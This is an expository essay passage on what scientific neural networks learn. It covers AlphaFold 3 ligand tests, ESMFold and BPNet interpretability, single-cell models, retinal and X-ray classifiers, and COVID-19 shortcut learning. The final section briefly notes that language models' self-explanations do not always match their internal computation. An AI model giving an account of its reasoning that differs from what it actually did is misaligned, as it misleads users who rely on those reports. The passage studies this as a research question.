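AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, called ligands. Programs that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together are called *co-folding* models. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models would still place a ligand in a binding site that could no longer hold it.

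Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged end in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
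|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the right site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | ATP in the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water | 0% | some movement, but ATP entirely inside the site in two models |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP still in the site, in much the same position |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay bound anyway. ATP can still touch the backbone, and nothing blocks its way into the site. The other two results are clear failures. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

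All four models may have learned CDK2 with ATP during training, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor that was not in the models' training data. Three of the models predicted nearly the same position for the inhibitor after every replacement. The fourth had placed it incorrectly before any replacement. In a larger test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly in the same position after each kind of change.

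The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative end with groups that carried a total charge of +3, AlphaFold 3 and another model, Boltz-1, moved the altered ATP partly out of the site. They also added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to its enzyme. Another model, Chai-1, moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulations, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. Chai-1 therefore seems to have moved the glucose too early, so moving a ligand is not in itself evidence that a model has learned the physics well.

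Masters and colleagues offer the same explanation that seems to fit the mutated proteins. The searches for relatives and templates probably return the same results after such small changes to the sequence, so most of the input still describes the original protein. Their experiments show that the models do not give the forces between atoms enough weight to override this information, but not whether the models represent those forces at all.

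The results also do not refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested AlphaFold 2 on the structure of proteins without ligands. AlphaFold 3 has a different design, and a network could accurately predict whether a chain suits a fold but not whether a pocket suits a drug.

### Inside the folding trunk

Changing a network's inputs cannot show where in the network a structure takes shape. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) looked for the location in ESMFold by copying activations from a protein with a hairpin into one without. In a hairpin, the chain turns back and runs alongside itself. Copying both kinds of representation throughout the trunk produced a hairpin in about 40% of cases. Copying activations in the language model or the structure module rarely did.

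Because this experiment changes the trunk's activations directly, it shows that ESMFold uses the information in them. Pasting the donor's hairpin sequence into the recipient worked less often than copying the activations, which suggests that the trunk adds information to the bare sequence. But copying activations in all 48 blocks is a blunt method. It shows where the relevant information is but doesn't reveal the rule by which the network predicts that a stretch of chain will form a hairpin.

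*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break down the same trunk into features, and a language model to name them. In the pair representation, 91% of the features were geometric, while sequence information stayed mostly in the other representation. The study then traced how features influence one another and found that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the connections. The remaining 27% might include unknown biochemistry, but they could also be mistakes in the tracing or naming, or quirks of the network unrelated to proteins.

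Interpretability research on ESM-2 has a similar limit. Posner and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders applied to it have found features for binding sites and common structural patterns, but these are well-established concepts. Rediscovering them shows that the method can find real biology, but no number of rediscoveries would show that it has found something new. An unfamiliar feature would count as new biology only if it led to a prediction about proteins that researchers could confirm in the laboratory.

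*Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a 2024 review, reports that separate training runs of OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, tended to go through similar stages, starting with a one-dimensional representation of the structure. This regularity slightly reduces the learning opacity of these models, though it does not reveal what the finished network has learned about folding.

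### What AlphaFold represents

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel use AlphaFold 2 to illustrate the no miracles argument for AI. They claim that AlphaFold 2 represents how a protein's sequence relates to its structure and relies on this representation to make predictions. They think it would be much less likely to succeed if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by breaking the laws of geometry. This example is not ideal because the designers built some of the geometry in, so the argument has to be about what the network learned beyond that.

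The conclusion that AlphaFold represents its target would be true in some sense under each of the three accounts. An energy function would represent something about why chains fold, co-evolutionary statistics would represent which parts of a protein touch, and a memory of solved structures would represent those structures. All three representations could be accurate. The experiments are therefore less useful for showing whether AlphaFold represents its target than for showing which aspect it represents. The aspect matters greatly to anyone who hopes to recover a new theory of folding.

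Galli (2023), in *Structure Representation of Deep-Learning Models*, defends the more easily established claim that the structures AlphaFold *produces* represent real proteins. A predicted structure can represent a protein whether the network derived it from physics, evolutionary patterns or memorized examples, just as a map can be accurate whether its maker surveyed the land or copied an older map.

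### Zakharova's trilemma

By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and scientists now use many of them without testing them first. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova asks whether such predictions are scientific knowledge and presents three claims that each seem reasonable but cannot all be true.

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows in the right way from a theory, law or mechanism that is.
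3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human being knows it or has any way to access it.

The second claim explains why astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061. They can derive its return from known laws. By contrast, suppose a guru had an excellent record of predicting Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. Zakharova thinks that the guru's next prediction would still not be scientific knowledge, because it would rest on a good record rather than a known principle.

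Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third, arguing that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding that is part of scientific knowledge even though no person knows it. Zakharova draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and need not be in anyone's mind. For results to count as such knowledge, Bird requires that they can be stated as claims, that some process filters out false ones, and that the results are used in further work.

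The predicted structures meet these conditions well, because scientists compare many of them with new measurements and use them in research. It is much less clear whether the hidden principle meets them. Nobody has stated it, so it can't be checked, and researchers build on it only by using the structures.

The experiments mainly limit the scope of the first claim. AlphaFold's record is excellent for natural proteins with many relatives, and the mutation and ligand tests do not change that. But they give scientists a reason not to treat untested predictions about heavily mutated proteins or unfamiliar drugs as knowledge, even when the model assigns those predictions high confidence.

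They have more serious consequences for Zakharova's solution, which assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding and defers the question of whether it uses shortcuts instead. If AlphaFold mostly recalls known structures, there may be no such principle. Its untested predictions would then not satisfy the second claim, and rejecting the third claim would not help. Roney and Ovchinnikov's results are the best evidence that AlphaFold contains something like a principle, but a score that ranks shapes well may still not explain why proteins fold.

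If AlphaFold relies mainly on co-evolution, it might not be necessary to reject the third claim. Biologists already understand why positions that touch tend to mutate together, so AlphaFold's predictions would rest partly on a known principle. The network's method of turning that evidence into the positions of individual atoms would remain opaque.

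## Gene regulation: binding rules confirmed at the bench, and networks that learned co-expression

Almost every cell in an animal has the same DNA, but a nerve cell and a skin cell use different genes. Proteins called transcription factors control much of this difference by binding to short patterns of DNA letters, called motifs, and switching genes on or off. Biologists know many motifs but few of the rules for combining them, such as how far apart two motifs can be if their factors are to help each other bind. As with protein folding, they therefore have no full set of rules to compare with a network's internals. But they can edit a few letters of DNA in living cells and measure what happens.

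### How BPNet's binding rules came out

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. Their experiment located each protein on the DNA almost to the letter and gave them about 148,000 regions of 1,000 letters each. BPNet receives the letters of a region and predicts how much of each factor binds there and at which positions. On chromosomes kept out of training, it predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding, with a correlation of 0.62 between its predictions and the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

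To find out which letters mattered, the team used a method that compares the prediction for a real sequence x with the prediction for a blank reference r, and divides the difference among the letters:

f(x) − f(r) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If the predicted binding is 10 for the real sequence and 2 for the blank one, the contributions add up to 8. A second program collected stretches of letters with high contributions, lined up the similar ones and averaged them into motifs.

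This method found things that counting letters would have missed or misread. Of the 51 patterns, 18 were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies are nearly identical throughout, so a count makes every letter look important, while the contributions pick out the few letters that affect binding. Retrotransposons also explained most of the strikingly common distances between motifs. Two motifs can sit 40 letters apart in hundreds of places because the copies inherited that spacing from one ancestral sequence.

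Contributions are less useful for studying how motifs work together. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, so the contributions of the two switches add up to nothing even though flipping either would change the output. Avsec and colleagues therefore also ran simulated experiments on BPNet. They put motif A into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, h(A). Then they added motif B at a distance d and recorded the new height at A, h(AB). The ratio

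h(AB) / h(A)

shows how much B helps the first factor bind. A ratio of 2 means that it doubles the predicted binding. By repeating this for many distances, and then swapping the roles of A and B, they obtained a curve for each pair.

The curves showed that a Sox2 motif strongly increases Nanog binding nearby, especially within 35 letters, but that a Nanog motif has no effect on Sox2 binding. A motif that Oct4 and Sox2 bind together increased the binding of other factors up to about 150 letters away. Roughly that length of DNA wraps around each of the protein spools on which cells store it, so Oct4 and Sox2 may be opening up the packed DNA for the other factors. When the team deleted motifs from real sequences instead of adding them to random ones, the effects were smaller but depended on distance in much the same way.

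The most surprising curve was Nanog's, which rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, as did the contributions around Nanog motifs. The DNA double helix makes a full turn every 10 or 11 letters, so motifs 21 letters apart are on the same side of the helix, while motifs 16 letters apart are on nearly opposite sides. Nanog seems to bind best when the motifs that help it are on its side.

Biologists had long suspected that such spacing might matter in gene regulation, but nobody had found it for Nanog. The spacing also shows up outside the network. In the original measurements, Nanog binds more strongly at the preferred distances, and *MEPP*, which presents a purely statistical method, reports that the positions of Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs repeat about every 10 letters.

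### Two edits in living cells

Avsec and colleagues then chose a region of the mouse genome with both a Sox2 and a Nanog motif, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

| Edited motif | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | lost at the motif | almost lost near the edit, weaker at the Nanog motif |
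| Nanog | no noticeable change | lost at the motif, weaker around it |

BPNet had predicted all four results. Researchers therefore took the hypothesis that Sox2 helps Nanog, but not the reverse, from a network and confirmed it by experiment, at least at one place in the genome.

The evidence for the helical spacing is less direct, because the edits destroyed motifs without changing the distance between them. A more direct test would insert five letters between two nearby motifs, which would turn one of them about halfway around the helix and should weaken Nanog binding. Inserting ten or eleven letters should restore most of the binding. The cause of the spacing is also unclear. Nanog may touch its partner proteins, or it may bind the side of the DNA that faces outward on a nucleosome.

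The simulated experiments change BPNet's input and record its output. The method for contributions works backwards through the layers, but it ends with a score for each letter of the input. Both show which regularities BPNet's predictions depend on, but not how its layers compute them. They therefore recovered a good deal of what BPNet had learned but left most of its inference opacity in place. The rhythm appeared in five versions of the network trained on different parts of the data, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

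Later work has applied the same approach to other data. *ChromBPNet* predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, and *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* finds combined motifs for a different set of factors. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* tested 138 combined motifs and found 67 whose parts had a significantly larger predicted effect together than separately. For p53, a well-studied factor, the best predicted spacing matched the known one. Some of the other predicted spacings may be new, but confirming them would require editing the DNA.

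### Genes that rise and fall together

BPNet's rules concern DNA letters a short distance apart. Biologists would also like a map of which genes control which others across the whole cell. Two transformers, Geneformer and scGPT, seemed promising sources for such a map because both learned from the activity of thousands of genes in each of about 30 million cells.

Genes can vary together without controlling each other. Suppose gene C switches on both A and B. Cells with a lot of A will also have a lot of B, so a network can predict one from the other very well. But if a biologist switches A off, B's level won't change. Measurements of undisturbed cells may look the same whether A controls B, B controls A, or C controls both.

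A transformer's attention weights determine how much its representation of one gene draws on its representation of another, and some researchers have interpreted these weights as showing which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared the weights with the results of experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a gene that responded higher than one that did not, and random guessing would give 0.5.

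| Basis of the score | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the responding gene varies from cell to cell | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Three such properties of the responding gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The methods in the last two rows don't use information about which gene the biologists turned down. Some genes respond easily to almost anything, and knowing which ones do is more useful than Geneformer's attention. Adding the attention weights to the three properties changed the result by less than 0.001 in both kinds of cell.

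Kendiukhov also disabled some of Geneformer's 324 attention units, called heads. Some heads match a database of known regulatory links fairly well. Disabling the 50 best matches had no significant effect on the score in leukaemia cells, while disabling 20 heads at random lowered it slightly. So the best-matching heads seem to contain information about regulation that contributes little to the score.

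This preprint has no positive control (a case where the same tests recover a known set of causal links), so the tests themselves could be at fault. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, and that a model may store information about regulation outside its attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the main stream of activations in both models. Between 29% and 59% of the features corresponded to known biology, such as groups of genes that work together. But the result was only 6.2% on a measure of how specifically the features respond when a gene is perturbed.

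### Simple baselines and disputed scores

If these models had learned which genes control which, they should be able to predict the effect of changing a gene. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used data from an experiment that boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. They fine-tuned scGPT, Geneformer and five other deep learning models on the single genes and half the pairs, then tested them on the remaining pairs. For comparison, they predicted each pair's effect by adding the two single-gene effects. If boosting A raises a third gene's expression by 2 units and boosting B raises it by 1, the prediction for boosting both is 3.

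Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum. Addition cannot predict when two genes together will do more or less than their separate effects suggest, but none of the deep models identified these cases better than a baseline that always predicts no change. In a second test, on single genes absent from the training data, the models that could attempt the task did not consistently beat the average response to the genes in the training set. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep models.

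The main reply is that the scoring was at fault. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 genes out of 1,000, each by 1 unit. A baseline that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10. A model that predicts all ten changes exactly, but is off by 0.11 on each of the other 990 genes, has a total of about 12 and so scores worse. Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, compared 13 measures on 14 datasets and checked whether each scored good predictions better than uninformative ones. On the measures that passed, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes even the sum of single effects.

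Measures can also overstate a model's accuracy. According to 2025 slides from EMBL, the institute where Huber works, perturbed cells tend to differ from untreated ones in similar ways whichever gene is involved. A model that predicts only this shared difference can score well on a popular measure even if it has learned nothing about the particular gene.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that over 1,200 teams entered the public competition, and that models had improved at telling perturbations apart but did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". Newer models include State, X-Cell and TxPert, which draws on several databases of known biological relationships. The next round may test them better, because Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell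 Challenge* (2026) requires predictions on six cell lines for which the models have had no perturbation data.

Even if the newer models clearly beat the average, that wouldn't settle whether they contain a map of regulation, because a model could do this by learning which groups of genes tend to respond together. The reply about scoring also doesn't affect the studies that looked inside Geneformer and scGPT.

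### Evo 2 and a blood test for Alzheimer's

Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to larger models trained on DNA. Evo 2 was trained on genomes from across the tree of life, and its developers found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, transcription factor binding sites, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists already knew about all of these, as they did about the features in protein language models.

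Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims to have found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by examining Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters built by its partner Prima Mente. Pleiades was trained on human DNA and on the methyl groups, small chemical tags, attached to it. Prima Mente used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire describes its findings in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

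Probes could read both the methyl tags and the length of a fragment from the model's activations. Goodfire then estimated how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the effect, and all nine varied with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to the tags. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but applying it to Alzheimer's was new.

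To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire built a simple weighted-sum classifier from 11 measures of fragment length and tried it on 25 people from a separate group of patients and controls. The chance that it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person was 0.78. Similar classifiers scored 0.55 using methyl tags and 0.54 using the fragments' cells of origin, and combining all three kinds of information gave a score of 0.84.

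These numbers are very uncertain because the test included only 25 people. The 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for the tags, so the test cannot show that length is the better signal. Fragment length may also reflect something other than the disease, such as how a clinic stored its blood samples. Testing a second group of people makes this less likely, but Goodfire acknowledges that such a confounder could explain the result. The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease. Goodfire sees this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that fails on new datasets would also perform at chance.

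The report is a company post, not a peer-reviewed paper, and Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim depends heavily on the words "foundation model", because Avsec and colleagues had published their Nanog results, with experiments, five years earlier using a smaller, specialised network. The Alzheimer's result is a reasonable hypothesis that came from looking inside a model, but it still needs the kind of test that confirmed the Sox2 rule.

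### Why the binding rules were easier to recover

Posner and colleagues cite the single-cell models and the orbit transformer to support their view that training must encourage explanatory structure. BPNet is a partial counterexample, because its designers trained it only to predict and researchers still learned a new rule from it.

The form of the data probably matters more. A factor's binding depends on the DNA sequence but does not change it, so a link between the two is less ambiguous than a link between the activities of two genes. The genome also contains the same motifs in many thousands of different arrangements, a little like a large set of experiments. These data still contain misleading coincidences, such as those involving retrotransposons, but such coincidences are easier to recognise than a hidden gene C.

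Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found something similar for single cells. Information from large collections of unperturbed cells improved their simple linear model only slightly, while information from perturbation experiments in another cell line improved it consistently and gave the best predictions of any method they tried. Perturbation data can distinguish one gene's effect on another from a third factor's effect on both.

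BPNet's rules were also easier to learn and check because they are local. A thousand letters of DNA are enough to predict where a factor binds within a region, and a two-letter edit can test the prediction. BPNet was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding, which probably also depends on the state of the surrounding DNA. A change in one gene's activity can spread through hundreds of others, so even a correct map of regulation would be harder to learn from the data and harder to check one link at a time.

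## Medical images: signals doctors had not seen, and shortcuts

Biologists could test BPNet's rules by editing two letters of DNA, but doctors cannot rearrange the blood vessels in a patient's eye to test what a network has detected there. This makes unexpected signals in medical images harder to identify.

### Men's and women's retinas

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They cannot tell from the photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, and the networks predicted a patient's sex with an area under the curve of 0.97.

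This is the same measure as in the earlier breast cancer example. Here it is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Suppose three men score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two women score 0.6 and 0.2. The man scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is called an area because it is the area under a graph that plots the share of men the network correctly labels male against the share of women it wrongly labels male, as the cut-off score varies.

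The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. For body mass index, they were barely better than guessing the average. The test patients were new to the networks, but they came from the same two sources as the training patients, a British research database and an American eye-screening service.

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to see where the information was. These maps highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. Ophthalmologists reviewed them without knowing which prediction each was for. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps for body mass index were often uniform or highlighted only the border of the photograph.

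When a map highlights the optic disc, the network could be using the disc's size, colour, edge or some other feature, and the map doesn't show which. Poplin and colleagues also made these maps with smaller, less accurate networks that they trained separately, so the maps may not show how the best network worked.

### From heat maps to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used such maps only as a source of ideas. They trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. They made heat maps and also altered photographs step by step so that the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

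From these pictures, the researchers listed 14 measurable differences to look for. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had not seen, then chose nine promising ones to retest on another 400. The table gives the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Predicted difference in men | 100 photographs | 400 new photographs | Confirmed? |
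|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| More vessel cover in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| More vessel cover overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
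| More vessel cover in the lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |

Every difference shrank on the new photographs, which is common when researchers pick the largest effects from a small sample. The maps were also limited in the case of the optic disc. They pointed to roughly the right place, but the only finding that held up there was the darker ring around the disc, and none of the predictions about the disc itself did.

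Delavari and colleagues do not report how much of the network's accuracy these features explain, but we can make a rough estimate. If a measurement has a bell-shaped distribution in each sex and the averages differ by d, then

area under the curve = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The best single feature, with d = 0.30, gives about 0.58. If all five confirmed features were independent, together they would reach about 0.65. They are probably worth less than that, because an eye with more branches will usually have more branching points too.

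Delavari and colleagues' own network scored 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another, so the features might account for much of its modest success. They would account for at most about a third of Poplin and colleagues' network's advantage over guessing. Another team, mentioned by Delavari and colleagues, used roughly 40 measurements to classify 77.9% of eyes correctly. But that team chose its measurements from clinical knowledge, so a network might not use the same ones. It also tested them all on the same data without correcting for the number of tests.

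People could learn to use the new features. When 26 ophthalmologists were shown one male and one female retina side by side, they picked the male one 52% of the time before a 15-minute lesson and 66% afterwards. The percentage in this kind of test is directly comparable to an area under the curve. Another 31 people with no experience of retinal images improved just as much. But the lesson included 50 practice pairs with answers, so some of the improvement may have come from cues that nobody described.

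The study therefore found small but real differences that people can understand. The altered photographs are some evidence that the network responds to prominent vessels. A more direct test would be to lighten only the ring around the optic disc in a man's photograph and check whether the network's "male" score falls.

Photographs of men and women can also differ because the two groups differ in health or age. In a follow-up study of people with diabetic eye disease, the same team matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026).

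### Race from X-rays

Researchers have had less success in explaining how networks predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021; published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022) used patients' self-reported race, which it treats as a social category distinct from genetic ancestry. For Black patients, the area under the curve was at least 0.97 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and at least 0.96 on those from other hospitals.

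They tested several explanations.

| Possible source of the information | Test | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | predict race from this number alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Differences in disease | predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Bone density | dim the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
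| One part of the image | blank out any one of nine squares | 0.90 to 0.91 |

None of these could explain the result alone. Banerjee and colleagues accept that a combination might, but could not identify one. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Heat maps did not help explain the network's predictions. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the area under the curve stayed above 0.86. If many parts of an image contain the same information, a map can highlight one of them even though the network would do almost as well without it.

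Later studies have looked more closely at how hospitals take and process the images. Burns and colleagues (2023) reduced chest X-rays to the number of pixels at each shade of grey, and a network could still identify race. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings contribute to the prediction, including the view (whether the rays enter through the patient's chest or back).

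Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used *RadDiff*, an AI system that describes how two sets of images differ, and also conclude that networks distinguish racial groups by differences in how the images were taken, not by anatomy. This conclusion is best treated as a suggestion, because the system's top answer was right for only 47% of the 57 comparisons in their benchmark.

In heart scans, anatomy may also contribute. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks could still predict race after researchers removed the heart from the image, and did worse when the image showed little except the heart. The most important regions included fat under the skin and image artefacts. Body mass index is a poor measure of where a person's fat is, so the earlier test of it doesn't rule out a role for fat distribution.

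A network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) used a probe to read race from a diagnostic network. The probe scored 0.64 on data from the original hospital and 0.62 on data from elsewhere. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the score on outside data to 0.59 but barely affected diagnosis.

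The network may not use this information, though. Sutariya and Petersen describe a control from earlier work, in which researchers could read race about as well from a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned a racial shortcut for diagnosis.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks of this kind to find out what they learned. They used 408 images of COVID-19 from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 images without it from one American hospital. Earlier teams had put their data together in much the same way.

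The networks did very well on new images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. For example, a network that starts at 0.99 and loses half of its advantage over guessing ends up at about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did worse on images from the other sources, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from a single region.

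The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the disease might have looked different in the two datasets. The images from papers were probably chosen because they showed clear signs of the disease, whereas some Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. The gap also remained when the researchers used simpler networks.

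This time heat maps gave a useful clue. They often highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested the clue by swapping the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the image without COVID-19 and fell about 280-fold for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

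The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make healthy X-rays resemble COVID-19 ones, and it clouded the lungs as well as changing the letters. So the data contained real signs of the disease alongside signals that were easier to learn.

### What a shortcut is accurate about

In the training data, X-rays with this style of lettering come from COVID-19 patients, but this is not true of X-rays in general. The network contains and uses an accurate hypothesis about which collection an image came from, but its designers wanted a hypothesis about the lungs.

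In this dataset, every image from one source is positive and every image from the other is negative, so a network that recognises the source perfectly will give the same answers as one that recognises the disease perfectly. More test images from the same sources cannot show which of the two a network has learned to recognise. In the probability form of the no miracles argument, a network that is inaccurate about the disease is then almost as likely to succeed as an accurate one, so success is hardly evidence of accuracy about the disease. It still supports the claim that the network has found *something* that goes with the label. Evidence is missing for the link between that something and the disease, and Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

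Defenders of the argument can reply that only success on new data should count, and that few shortcuts would work at another hospital. The COVID-19 result partly supports them, because the networks did much worse in Spain, but other networks kept most of their performance.

| Prediction | Same source | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from chest X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | high | half of the performance lost |
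| Diseases from chest X-rays (Sutariya and Petersen) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Race from chest X-rays, Black patients (Banerjee and colleagues) | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Race from chest CT scans (Banerjee and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |

The figures for race weaken the reply because they show that a signal unrelated to disease can carry over to new hospitals almost perfectly. A diagnostic network that relied on it could therefore work well there too. The figures also don't identify the signal. All the hospitals were American, and if they tend to image Black and white patients under different conditions, a network could predict race at all of them by recognising those conditions.

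DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about sex. Suppose that 60% of COVID-19 patients and 40% of other patients are men at both the old hospital and the new one. A network that recognises only sex will have an area under the curve of 0.60 at both, without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise sex and the X-ray view well at new hospitals, and that the two datasets shared some differences in how patients were positioned. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. They did not measure how much of the half that remained in Spain came from shortcuts that also work at new hospitals, but if the loss there was all due to shortcuts, even a small amount would make the conclusion correct.

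A model's success at a new hospital rules out only shortcuts specific to the old one. To rule out a shortcut that also works at other hospitals, researchers need data in which it is not correlated with the disease, such as equal numbers of men and women among patients with and without the disease, or images with swapped letters. They can do this only for shortcuts they have thought of.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one particular shortcut. If a "detective" can separate positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.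 DeGrave and colleagues had taken their COVID-19 images from one of those three, a Spanish collection. They combined these with images of healthy people from another collection, and their networks still found shortcuts in the combined data.

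## Language models: what they compute, what they know and what they say

Users can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which doctors cannot do with a network that labels X-rays as COVID-19. The model will usually give a clear and plausible explanation. Researchers can now sometimes compare such an explanation with the computation inside the model, and the two do not always match. The explanations therefore do not reliably make language models less opaque.

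### How Claude adds 36 and 59

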